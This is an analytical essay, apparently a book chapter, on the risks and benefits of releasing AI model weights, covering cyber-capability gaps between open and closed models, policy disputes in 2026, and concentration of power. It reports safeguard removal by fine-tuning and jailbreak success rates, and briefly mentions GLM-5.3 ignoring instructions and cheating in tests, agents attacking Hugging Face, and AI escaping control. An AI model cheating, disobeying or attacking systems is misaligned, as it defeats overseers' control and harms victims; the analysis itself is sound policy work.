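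Selective publication does more harm than delay, because it can mislead people. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* cites former staff who said DeepMind held back research that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and research that revealed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Suppose a company tests a safeguard ten times, it works five times, and the company publishes only the successes. Outsiders would think the safeguard had never failed, and other companies might adopt it on that basis.

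Even safety reports on finished products can come late. In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a breach of trust over its delayed report on Gemini 2.5 Pro (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust*). A company can cite competition as a reason to keep a training method secret, but competition is a poor excuse for withholding evidence about how a model behaves. Users and regulators need that evidence while the model is in use, and the company may have replaced the model by the end of a six-month embargo.

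## What has the release of model weights shown so far?

If a developer releases a model's weights, outsiders can test the model without waiting for a late safety report. But the developer gives up nearly all control over what people do with the model.

### What a developer gives up

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outsiders found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't do the same if gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August, had a similar problem. OpenAI could stop offering the model, but it couldn't delete the copies people had already downloaded. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the two cases and notes that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million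 times a month.

A developer also can't make anyone install a fix. It can publish a corrected version, but the people who want to exploit the flaw have the most reason to keep the old one.

Developers also can't monitor how a released model is used, because it runs on other people's computers. Casper and colleagues add that researchers struggle even to find out how widely an open-weight model has spread. People modify models and repost them, often in other countries, and anyone along the way can add a hidden harmful behavior.

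Users can also remove a model's safeguards by training it further. Casper and colleagues write that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make this harder. People have already fine-tuned thousands of open language models to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

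People often find prompts that get past a closed model's safeguards too, but the company can then fix the weakness for everyone at once.

### Marginal risk

A list of the harmful things people can do with an open-weight model exaggerates the effect of releasing it, because some of those people could have done the same things anyway. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out six steps for estimating it:

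1. Specify the threat, including who would attack whom and how.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. Work out how well existing defences deal with that risk.
4. Gather evidence of how much an open model adds to it.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

When they checked earlier studies of misuse against these steps, they found that many had left some out.

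Suppose 150 criminal groups can already break into hospital networks, using their own skills and existing tools. A new open-weight model would raise that number to 250, so the release would add 100 groups. If hospitals then use the same model to fix enough flaws to stop half of the 250, 125 can still get in, which is fewer than the 150 before the release.

The result depends heavily on what the new model is compared with. It may add a lot to what people can do with a search engine but very little to what they can do with last month's open model. If each of ten releases increases the number of capable attackers by 10%, every developer can truthfully say that its own release made little difference, yet the number of attackers has grown to 2.6 times its original size. OpenAI's reasoning about the last stage of GPT-2's release had the same flaw.

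Marginal risk also depends on timing. If another developer would have released an equally capable model three months later, the first release adds about three months of danger. Estimating marginal risk therefore requires knowing how far apart the leading models are.

### How far behind open models are

In October 2026, the top eight models on the testing company Artificial Analysis's leaderboard were all closed, but open models trailed by only a few months, according to newsroomamerica.com's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026).

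In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, measured the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI matched each open model with a closed one that performed about as well, then counted the months between their release dates. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June.

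AISI tested GLM-5.2 in two ways. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that usually need at least ten years' experience in cybersecurity. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. The second was a long attack on a simulated network. Taking over one of these networks requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out almost seven months before it.

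AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It trusts the simulated networks less than the short tasks because it has fewer simulated networks, and because a model may stall on one if it can't follow a long plan, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so AISI's results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

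*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 at hacking. Its overall ability was closer to that of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Open models were also much cheaper to run at the developers' advertised prices:

| Open model | Closed model it matched on short tasks | Gap | Cost per short task (open / closed) | Cost of one long attack (open / closed) |
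| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $6.12 / $15.17 | $46 / $85 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 / $12.50 | $1.19 / $85 |

Paying $85 for one attempt won't deter a criminal who expects to steal thousands of dollars. The price matters more for large campaigns, because 1,000 attempts would cost $85,000 with Opus and $1,190 with V4-Pro. But V4-Pro was worse at long attacks, so a criminal might need more attempts with it. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that security researchers were worried about how cheap and accessible advanced hacking was becoming.

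AISI regards the gap as time to prepare. Defenders who can use the best closed models have a few months to fix flaws before anyone can download a model that finds them. But AISI warned that its estimate was not a prediction of whether open models would soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models that had made unusually large advances in hacking in April.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced its next model, GLM-5.3, on August 14. The company said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners got access first.

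In *GLM-5.3*, Cornelißen (2026) notes that Z.ai, in its documentation, called the model's hacking ability "emergent" and said it had developed faster than expected. The ability can't have been a complete surprise, because Z.ai had trained the model by having it practise finding vulnerabilities. The weights were on Hugging Face by August 28.

Z.ai published test results comparing GLM-5.3 with its own previous model and with Mythos 5, a later Anthropic model available only to vetted organisations. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to attack a program.

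| Z.ai's figures | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding known flaws (CyberGym) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into exploits (ExploitBench) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 |
| The same in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 |

Baptista and Chen reported that GLM-5.3 was slightly better than Mythos 5 at finding flaws but much worse at turning them into working attacks. The comparison with GLM-5.2 is more useful for judging marginal risk, though, because criminals could already download GLM-5.2 and couldn't easily get Mythos 5. GLM-5.3 completed 3.6 times as many attack tasks as GLM-5.2 in two hours.

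Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, doesn't seem to have offered attackers the same capabilities as GLM-5.3. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most severe outcome on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks in a joint American and British test. GLM-5.3 therefore probably added a good deal to the hacking capabilities anyone could download.

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17 and found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. On September 29, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview. Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as the first model able to build sophisticated exploits from start to finish by itself.

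GLM-5.3 produced working browser exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). If both models had the same number of attempts, their success rates were 12% and 14%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An open model therefore roughly matched Mythos Preview on this test in less than five months, within AISI's estimate of the gap.

Fasano and colleagues also tried to get past the safeguards. In simulated tests, simple techniques worked 64% to 100% of the time on GLM-5.3 and never on Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic knew the techniques and could prepare Claude for them, which may explain part of the difference. Stronger safeguards on GLM-5.3 would also have made less difference than the percentages suggest. They would mainly have stopped people without the skill to fine-tune the model, since anyone with that skill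 could still remove them.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. This is a good reason to be cautious about the comparison of safeguards, which favors Anthropic's own product. It's a weaker reason to doubt that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking, since CAISI and Z.ai agree that it is. Jensen Huang, who wants more open American models, also has a commercial interest, because he runs Nvidia, which sells the chips people use to run them.

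In October, the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. One success may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying, but failed attempts on a real network may alert its owner.

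None of these scores directly measures how much damage a model could do. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* explains that ExploitBench uses known flaws, some of which models may have seen in training. ExploitBench doesn't test whether a model can find new flaws or prepare an exploit for use in a real attack.

### Looking for real attacks

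On October 6, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert pointed out that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. According to Blanco, Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models, which people had been arguing about since July.

The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, because people would notice widespread damage even if they didn't know which model had caused it. It is only weak evidence that criminals weren't using GLM-5.3. A company may find misuse of its closed model in its conversation records and report it, but someone who runs GLM-5.3 privately leaves no such record.

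Suppose there was a 50% chance that GLM-5.3 had helped with a serious attack by October 6, and that if it had, there was a 10% chance investigators would have publicly traced the attack to it by then. Hearing of no such attack should lower the probability that one happened only to about 47%.

On October 30, Lambert (2026) reconsidered the danger in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October". Lambert describes this wave as the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialise. One of the disclosures affected GitLab, a service where programmers store and share code. Lambert also mentions reports that billions of dollars were stolen from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, but warns that cryptocurrency companies suffered large thefts long before this.

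A disclosure often means that a defender found the flaw first, so a surge in disclosures can be good news if people fix the flaws in time. Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *AI #192* on October 29 that people trying to expose weaknesses had carried out most of the important hacks so far, so there had been no major damage. Mowshowitz didn't expect this to last.

These events are stronger evidence about AI in general than about open weights, because closed models can also find flaws. To estimate what GLM-5.3 added, investigators would need to know which models attackers used and whether a closed model would have refused to help them.

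### What people have gained from open weights

Some safety research is impossible without weights. Interpretability researchers have to read the numbers a model computes at each step, and often change them to see what happens. They may also need to train dozens of altered versions of the model. Sheshadri and colleagues did both with Meta's Llama when they tested tools for detecting hidden behaviors.

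Open weights have also helped researchers study how training a model on a narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated ways. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues examined an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They found a pattern in its internal calculations that accompanied the bad behavior, and suppressing the pattern made the model behave much better. Suppressing the same pattern also improved versions of the model trained on other bad data. Nobody outside Alibaba could have run this experiment if the company had offered the model only through a chat window.

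Researchers can also study models close to the frontier. Casper and colleagues cite DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model whose release allowed independent safety research, including work by the interpretability company Goodfire. AISI's Model Transparency team also relies on open weights for some of its research. Because released weights stay the same, other researchers can repeat an experiment years later, whereas the provider of a closed model may change or withdraw it.

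A company could give vetted researchers the same access without releasing the weights publicly, but it could also refuse researchers it expected to be critical.

Developers of open-weight models can't choose their auditors in this way. AISI and Irregular didn't need Z.ai's agreement to test its models, and neither did Anthropic, a competitor. METR, by contrast, could see only the internal evidence that Anthropic agreed to show it. But auditors also need information that weights don't show, including what data a company trained on, what happened during training, and whether the company ignored warnings from its own staff.

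Open weights also help organisations that can't send their data to an AI company. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* gives the example of security teams whose code, activity logs or vulnerability reports have to stay on internal systems. These teams can run GLM-5.2 themselves, but they then have to control access, keep records and watch for misuse, tasks that a closed model's provider would partly handle.

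Evidence of defensive use includes Z.ai's ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). How much this improves security depends on how serious the flaws are and how many the projects fix.

### Attackers and defenders

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders can use the same model to search the same program for vulnerabilities, and defenders can sometimes start first. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model. A delay of a few months thus had a large benefit. Z.ai's two-week delay gave its partners much less time.

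Finding a flaw protects people only after someone writes a fix and users install it. If a tenth of the users who are still exposed install the fix each day, 48% of users remain exposed after a week and 4% after a month. Releasing the fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw. A model that quickly turns known flaws into exploits is most dangerous while users are still installing the fix. ExploitBench measures roughly this ability, and GLM-5.3's score was more than double GLM-5.2's.

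Lawfare published an argument that governments should concentrate on making computer systems more secure, because keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". In this view, governments should prepare for everyone to have a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. That hasn't happened yet. Cornelißen reports that GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, far more than most desktop computers have, though a criminal can rent a suitable machine.

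Better security is worth paying for whether or not companies release weights. Even if criminals will eventually get every dangerous model, defenders can use the time until then. A six-month delay is more useful to an organisation that installs fixes within a week than to one that takes a year.

Defence is harder in biology, where Dario Amodei expects it to lag behind attack. A virus can spread by itself, but health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time. Regulators approved the first Covid-19 vaccines about 11 months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast. AI may shorten the design stage, but people still have to test, manufacture and distribute each vaccine.

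Attackers also face more obstacles in biology. A model can carry out much of a cyberattack by itself, but making a biological weapon takes materials, equipment and practical skill. In 2025 the research group Active Site ran a randomised trial with 153 novices doing laboratory tasks related to virology. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% completed the main set of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet, and the difference was not statistically significant.

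That result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025. But so few people in either group finished that the trial could have missed a moderate effect, and models have improved a lot since then. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons.

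A company that released such a model's weights couldn't rely on safeguards of that kind, because users could remove many of them. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did. AISI warns against using its cyber results to draw conclusions about other abilities, so the gap between open and closed models in biology may be longer or shorter than four to seven months.

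A government could therefore reasonably permit the release of a model that is good at hacking but object to one that is good at virology, even though there is more evidence so far that AI helps hackers. Defenders can fix a lot of software if releasing the hacking model turns out to be a mistake, but they may have no adequate defence for months if the virology model is released and misused.

### Misuse and loss of control

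Most of this evidence is about people who misuse a model on purpose, and little of it is about whether releasing weights makes AI systems more likely to escape human control.

Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model cheated in testing. These findings don't show that openness caused the misbehavior, because closed models have the same problem. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July, for example, were OpenAI's.

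Release could still make such misbehavior more dangerous. If researchers discovered that a widely used closed model had a hidden aim, its developer could withdraw it, but nobody could withdraw an open-weight model. Many of the people running the open-weight model might also not monitor it at all. Casper and colleagues note that fine-tuning can bring out harmful behavior even when the person doing it has a harmless purpose, so a model that behaved well in its developer's tests may behave worse after someone adapts it for customer service.

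On the other hand, outside researchers are more likely to discover a hidden aim in a model if they can examine its weights. Because the most capable models are closed, the first AI system able to escape human control may do so inside a company, before anyone has decided whether to release it.

AISI's tests on simulated networks come closest to measuring part of this danger, because an AI system trying to spread by itself would need to break into computers without human help. GLM-5.2 stalled partway through the 32-step attack. That test measured what the model can do when told to attack, and a test for loss of control would also have to measure whether it would attack without being told. The tests of GLM-5.3 also don't measure whether its release helped other developers catch up with the leaders, the effect of openness that worried Bostrom most.

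## Does openness keep AI out of the hands of a few?

If openness helps other developers catch up, it may make a careless launch more likely. But for someone who mainly fears that one company or government will gain lasting power over everyone else, helping others catch up may be the best reason for openness.

Elon Musk argued that openness would keep AI out of the hands of a few when he helped to found OpenAI in 2015. In an interview that Bostrom quotes, Musk said the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", because if everyone had it, no small group could have an "AI superpower".

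The argument doesn't depend on anyone having bad intentions, because even a well-meaning company can make bad decisions for people who had no say in them. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), Elizabeth Seger, a researcher in AI policy, and her colleagues counted decentralising control over AI among the main benefits of releasing models. In *Democratising AI* (also 2023), Seger and other colleagues distinguished four things that people may want to spread: the use of AI, the ability to develop it, the profits, and the power to decide how to govern it. Releasing a model's weights does much more to spread the use of AI than the power to govern it.

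*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a July 2026 open letter from technology companies, argues that if everyone relies on a few closed models, each model is a single point of failure, competition weakens, and critical technology is left "in the hands of a few providers". A customer who holds a model's weights can keep using the model even if its developer raises prices, withdraws it or goes bankrupt.

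Hugging Face ran into this dependence that month when it tried to analyse the attack by OpenAI's agents. It had to send the attackers' commands and code to closed frontier models, whose safeguards couldn't distinguish its requests from a hacker's. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes how the company instead ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own hardware. GLM-5.2 worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which would usually have taken days. A closed developer could fix this problem by giving trusted defenders a version with fewer restrictions, but the developer would still decide whom to trust.

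### Capture and coordination

Bostrom agrees with part of Musk's argument. When no developer is far ahead of the others, any one of them is less likely to become powerful enough to monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, so more people's preferences may shape the future. The value of this depends on whose preferences would otherwise prevail.

But he thinks openness also makes a "singleton" less likely. A singleton is a world order with one coordinated decision-making agency at the highest level, able to solve major problems of global cooperation. It could be a dictatorship or a democratic world government, so a person can consistently oppose capture by a small group and still want a singleton. A singleton would probably be easier to set up if only a few parties had advanced AI and needed to agree.

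Bostrom's main reason for wanting one is that attack may be much easier than defence. He imagines biotechnology advancing until anyone can cheaply engineer a microorganism that devastates the natural environment, while protection remains prohibitively expensive. If many independent groups have the technology, one of them will eventually release the organism, perhaps by accident, in a war, as part of a blackmail attempt or out of a desire to end the world.

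Suppose each group has a 0.1% chance of a release in any year. The chance of at least one release reaches 50% in about seven years with a hundred groups, and in about 139 years with five. Having fewer groups therefore gives people much more time, but the danger goes away only if somebody can stop every group.

He argues that superintelligent AIs may invent many technologies, and that if even one strongly favours attackers, a world that can't coordinate has no way to escape the danger. He doesn't predict that biology will favour attackers this strongly. Current evidence doesn't settle the question, since defence looks much harder in biology than in cybersecurity.

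His other reason concerns AI systems that have feelings, if such systems ever exist. Owners would have an incentive to keep copying their digital workers until another copy would earn only enough to pay for its electricity and hardware, and the copies might be miserable. If a country passed a law to protect them, owners could move the software to another country almost instantly.

Bostrom concludes that, for anyone trying to minimise existential risk, openness seems to make the political problem worse overall. This conclusion is weaker than his argument about pausing. Secrecy can reduce the number of groups with advanced AI, but it doesn't make those groups cooperate. A dictatorship that controlled a superintelligence might also be able to suppress every challenge, so its rule could be as permanent as extinction. Whether openness is worth the loss of coordination therefore depends on how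 likely a small group controlling advanced AI is to be a good one, which Bostrom doesn't estimate.

### Whether chips or ideas are scarce

Openness also affects whether power stays with those who already have it. When developers share algorithms, computing power matters more. People can buy chips, many countries have some, and governments can partly control them, so people's influence after advanced AI would roughly match the wealth and power they had before it.

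If AI research is kept secret, one company might make a breakthrough that nobody else knows about. Bostrom thinks this is more likely than one company controlling most of the world's chips. People therefore have a reason to support openness if they would rather leave the future to existing governments, elites and ordinary people, in proportion to their present wealth and power, than to whichever laboratory got lucky.

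The effect reverses if chips are plentiful and only one idea is missing. Complete secrecy strongly favours large groups, because each group has to make every discovery itself. With openness, a small group can use everyone else's work and add the missing idea.

Suppose one laboratory has 1,000 researchers and a hundred other groups have ten each. If a group's chance of winning is proportional to its size, as Bostrom suggests it might be under openness, the large laboratory has a 50% chance of winning, and otherwise one of the small groups wins. If the chance rises with the square of a group's size, as it might under secrecy, the large laboratory wins 99% of the time. In this example, openness makes it more likely that a few unknown people gain control of the future, which is the opposite of what Musk wanted.

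Governments might also take over a leading AI project. Bostrom expects openness about capabilities to make this easier, because officials could see when and where to intervene. Openness about code makes it harder, because the knowledge is already spread across many countries, which leaves less for any one government to seize.

### Who has the computing power

In 2017 Bostrom thought it was unclear which would be scarce. In 2026, computing power is clearly scarce for anyone who wants to train a frontier model. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated which chips were in one of China's largest AI data centres. They counted and measured the cooling units in satellite photographs, worked out how much electricity the computers could use, and combined this with Huawei's chip sales.

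They estimate that the site can do as much computing as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, but even the top of the range is about an eighth of Colossus 2's capacity.

| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity of the two sites, in H100-equivalents | About 1.1 million (Colossus 2) | 81,000 (Horinger) |
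| Performance of one leading chip, in H100-equivalents | About 2.5 (Nvidia B200 or B300) | About 0.76 (Huawei Ascend 910C) |
| AI investment by the largest technology companies in 2025 | At least $350 billion | Under $40 billion |

The investment figures come from *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Estimates of America's lead over China in total computing power vary. Dan Wang says in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* that America has about seven times as much, while Parrack (2026) says nine times in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% as much as America, which would make the ratio 20 to 1.

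Computing power is also concentrated within the United States. According to Epoch AI, the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the sites that have held the record belong to a few companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX. Horinger, which cost an estimated $6.4 billion, would have been about the largest in the world in August 2024. Few universities, startups or small countries could therefore afford to build even a data centre two years behind the largest.

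Open weights let these groups skip the training, and many have done so. Cheung and Wang report that in 2025, for the first time, people downloaded Chinese open models more often than American ones. Developers have made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, and Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on Qwen.

Running a very large model still takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte per weight, they would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, leaving none for the computation itself. Hospitals and universities can use the model if they compress the weights or rent the chips, but the hardware requirement limits how much they can use it.

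That limit will matter more as AI does more of the work. Parrack argues that a country with more computing power can run more AI researchers and more experiments at the same time. The same is true of companies. If a model's weights are open, a university with 1,000 chips and a company with a million can use equally capable AI, but the company can run about a thousand times as many copies.

People who depend on open weights also depend on someone continuing to release them. Alibaba kept the weights of its most powerful Qwen 3.6 model secret, then went back to releasing its top models with Qwen 3.8. People with older weights could keep using them, but had no say in whether they would get better ones. Sharma (2026) warns in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that Chinese companies can give models away and make customers depend on related services they sell.

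Open weights therefore seem to be a reasonable check on a company's power over prices and customers, but a much weaker check on a company that gets far ahead. Wang estimates that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. If AI systems were improving themselves quickly, whoever was ahead might gain a decisive advantage before anyone released comparable weights.

### The dispute of July 2026

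The politics of open models changed on July 16, when the Chinese startup Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 and promised to release its weights. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) reports that within a day K3 had replaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a well-known ranking of models for building web interfaces. It was the first Chinese model to lead that ranking, though Moonshot acknowledged that K3 still trailed the most powerful closed models.

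On July 20, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. American companies were using more of these models because they were cheaper and nearly as good, so a ban could have entrenched OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* cites a *New York Times* report that officials also considered sanctions, a trade blacklist and a rule against American cloud companies doing business with the models' developers.

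Officials mainly complained about theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in an interview on July 21 that the administration supported open-source models but could sanction foreign companies that stole from American ones (SiliconANGLE, *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, then accused Moonshot of secretly distilling American models on a large scale. Dean Ball, who works for OpenAI, doubted that distillation could explain K3's performance. His doubt deserves some weight because his employer stood to gain from the accusation.

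Nvidia and Microsoft led the reply, the open letter of July 24. The companies that signed asked the government to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models and to help startups and researchers get computing power. They admitted that developers can't control weights after release, but thought banning open weights was the wrong response. They also defended distillation as a normal technique, but accepted that the law should deal with unlawful copying. The letter started with 25 signatories and had 235 by August 2 (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*).

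Google and OpenAI signed over the weekend, although OpenAI had just been warning officials about the risks of powerful open models. Anthropic did not sign. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that critics, including White House adviser David Sacks, accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business.

On July 27, the day Moonshot released K3's weights, Anthropic published a response from Amodei. He wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that a ban on American businesses using Chinese ones would protect companies like his from competition without making anyone safer. Such a ban would apply to legitimate businesses, and criminals are unlikely to be among them. The most dangerous Chinese model might also be one that its developer trained in secret and gave only to the army and security services.

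Amodei asked for three other things. The first was to stop selling China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling. The second was to act against industrial-scale distillation, which he said could bring Chinese developers to within a few months of American ones. The third was to require safety testing for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He thought testing would have to include China to be effective.

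Nearly everyone involved had money at stake:

| Party | What it did | Its commercial interest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Led the letter | Sells chips, which people need to run open models |
| Microsoft | Led the letter | Rents out computers on which customers can run many companies' models |
| Startups and software companies | Signed | Pay less if they can choose between cheap models |
| Google and OpenAI | Signed late | Earn money mainly from closed models, but also release open ones |
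| Anthropic | Opposed a ban and the letter's claims about safety | Sells closed models; chip controls and action on distillation would hold back its Chinese rivals |
| Moonshot | Released K3 | Gains attention, customers and a share of revenue from companies that host the model |

The two sides disagreed less than the publicity suggested. Both opposed a ban and wanted narrow legal remedies for large-scale theft. Amodei agreed that open weights widen access and give customers more control, but he rejected the letter's claims that openness necessarily makes AI easier to safeguard, or helps defenders more than attackers.

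The companies that signed the letter worried about a few suppliers, while Amodei worried mostly about authoritarian governments. Chip controls may keep such governments from taking the lead, but they don't reduce the concentration of chips in a few American companies, including Anthropic's partner Amazon. A ban on Chinese models would have made American customers more dependent on those few suppliers without taking any chips away from the Chinese government.

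The administration dropped the idea of a ban after the outcry and turned to making American models more competitive. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration still had not blacklisted any Chinese developer over distillation. Anthropic added its own technical defences against distillation.

Amodei got some of the chip controls he wanted on November 16, when the Commerce Department restricted China's use of advanced American chips through data centres in other countries (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

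### What China wants from openness

In a speech in Shanghai the day after Moonshot announced K3, China's president, Xi Jinping, praised open source and also called for AI to be secure and controllable. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, interprets this to mean that the government wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them.

Openness helps China cope with its shortage of chips. A company that can't serve all its customers can let others host its model, and developers around the world will improve it for free. Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to published weights, which makes Nvidia's software less important. Openness also helps Chinese companies sell their technology abroad. A product director at Z.ai said that Americans wouldn't accept a Chinese company's online service, so the company had to release its weights to enter the market.

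Cheung and Wang add that China, like the American companies, favors open models partly to avoid depending on others. With the weights, the Chinese government, army and banks can run a model offline on classified data, and no foreign supplier can cut them off. But some Chinese scholars also see open models as a way to gain influence over other countries. One law professor argues that countries that adopt Chinese models will naturally accept the technical standards and rules that come with them.

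The Chinese government has begun to decide which models can leave the country. At a meeting that China's highest court held in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed three levels of control. Developers would only have to register basic open models. Frontier models would face export controls and security reviews, and developers would generally not release technology central to national security.

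On October 16, China's government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying some models overseas but not access to them through an online service. Six days later, an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and another developer, MiniMax, had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026)).

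Under these proposals, the government would most tightly control downloadable models, which foreign users can run without depending on the company that made them. A Chinese company can cut off anyone who uses only its online service. The rest of the world's access to the best open models would then depend partly on a government's permission, so it would be odd to rely on those models as a check on concentrated power.

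Chinese officials also don't seem to think that open weights threaten their power. Webster suggests this is because the state checks people's identities and monitors the platforms where they might organise, developers build some political restrictions into the models, and the best models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity. If Webster is right, a one-party state can let its companies give their best models to everybody and lose very little control at home. Musk's argument assumes that having AI gives people power, but they may also need chips and the freedom to organise.

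## What lies between fully open and fully closed?

Publishing a model's weights gives everyone permanent access to them at the same time. A developer that wants only some of the effects of openness can let defenders use the model first, publish a version that lacks dangerous knowledge, or let outsiders study weights that stay on its own computers.

### Giving defenders a head start

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to sell Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because criminals could have used it for hacking. It gave the model to about 50 partners instead, starting with organisations whose software many others depend on, and called the arrangement Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May 22, reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version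 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

Fixing the flaws was often much slower than finding them. Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which often rely on volunteers to maintain their code. The model flagged 6,202 flaws as serious. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,094 were real and serious. At that rate, about 3,900 of the 6,202 would be real and serious. By the time of the update, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

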